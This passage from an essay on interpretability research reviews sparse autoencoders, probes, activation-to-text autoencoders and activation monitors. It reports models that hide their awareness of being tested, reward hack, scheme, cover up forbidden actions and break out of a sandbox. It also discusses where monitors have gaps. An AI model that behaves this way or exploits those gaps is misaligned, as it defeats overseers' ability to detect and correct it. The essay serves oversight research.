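In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders, even at spotting low-quality data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the concepts behind them.

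Google DeepMind's team said it made this research a lower priority because of its own results and similar ones elsewhere. It mentioned reasoning models only as one of the subjects it wanted to study next.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering in favor of what it called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers using this approach choose a safety problem, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought and training probes.

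This time the team named reasoning models as one of several causes. Existing techniques struggled with long chains of thought, large models and agents. A model also picks each token partly at random, which breaks methods that trace an influence back through a smooth calculation. The team was also disappointed with the progress made in years of reverse-engineering, and newer models showed behaviour such as reward hacking and scheming, which made practical work more attractive.

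The Google DeepMind team's main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations, then subtracted that direction while the model worked. This method, known as steering, made the model less aware that it was being tested, and the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method. The Google DeepMind team thinks it possible but unlikely that the direction also contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it.

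### Reading activations when the text says less

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

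Reasoning models were again part of the stated cause, but the concern was now that their written reasoning was becoming less useful. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2's greater ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra. The year's incidents were another reason, because investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real system or tried to cover up a forbidden action.

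Linear probes are the most established alternative to reading the text. They take very little compute, because they use activations that the model computes anyway, so they can serve as a first filter. If a probe flags 1% of a million requests, a reviewing model that needs more compute has to read only 10,000 of them. However, the AUROC of 0.999 is for detecting harmful intent in a user's request. Training a probe to detect a model's own hidden intentions is much harder, because researchers rarely have reliable examples of them.

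Reward hacking is easier to confirm, since a stricter set of tests can often show which attempts cheated. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes probes that detect it in real time. The probes could help catch simple cheats, which a model can carry out without mentioning them in its reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, though, and the evidence does not establish the title's claim. The signal could mean that the model recognises it is cheating, or it could reflect features of the tasks on which models tend to cheat.

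A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool that translates activations into text. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. For example, if the activations encode that the user is probably a nurse, a description that mentions this should allow a better reconstruction, so training favours it.

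The reward measures only the reconstruction and does not require the description to be true or readable. The two copies could therefore develop a private code, much as Demski feared o1 would. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. Investigating agents with the tool also did better than baseline agents at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

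Monitors that read activations are not yet ready to replace those that read the text. Lindsey writes that the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors. In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI described methods that read a model's internals as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losing other kinds of oversight. Linear probes were starting to enter production, while developers used more advanced methods only experimentally. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published that December, still describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

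### The case for full reverse-engineering

A monitor that finds nothing may have missed something, but complete reverse-engineering of a model could reveal a goal that nobody had thought to look for, or support a claim that the model has no such goal. Google DeepMind still regards the approach as "one bet among several". At the end of 2025, reverse-engineering also seemed to have more researchers than the pragmatic approach. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 full-time-equivalent staff, compared with 30 to 60 in its *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025).

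A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement objected that researchers can rarely predict how a major breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its eventual benefits, let alone benefits within the roughly ten years Google DeepMind has in mind. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

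The disagreement depends partly on how much of a network people can understand. Google DeepMind suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Interpretability's successes so far have come from the clear structure. Understanding that structure may be enough to investigate common faults, but a rare and dangerous behaviour could depend on the messy rules.

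Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is more optimistic and argues that the field misdiagnosed its main obstacle. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, and they blamed superposition. Cammarata instead blames flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. With later architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, they can study neurons directly, without an autoencoder.

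Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, understanding individual neurons falls far short of explaining why an agent broke out of a sandbox after writing thousands of tokens. But if correct, the hypothesis would remove one of the main reasons to think reverse-engineering is hopeless.

Work on sparse autoencoders has also continued. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called them a valuable tool and described a new version. Some of their critics are open to more ambitious designs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says it is reasonable for researchers with a promising idea to keep working on sparse autoencoders, provided they do not assume that current versions work well.

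Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious methods by their results on practical tasks, as it judged sparse autoencoders. Researchers could test Cammarata's hypothesis the same way, by checking whether a handful of a model's own neurons can detect harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts as well as a linear probe can.
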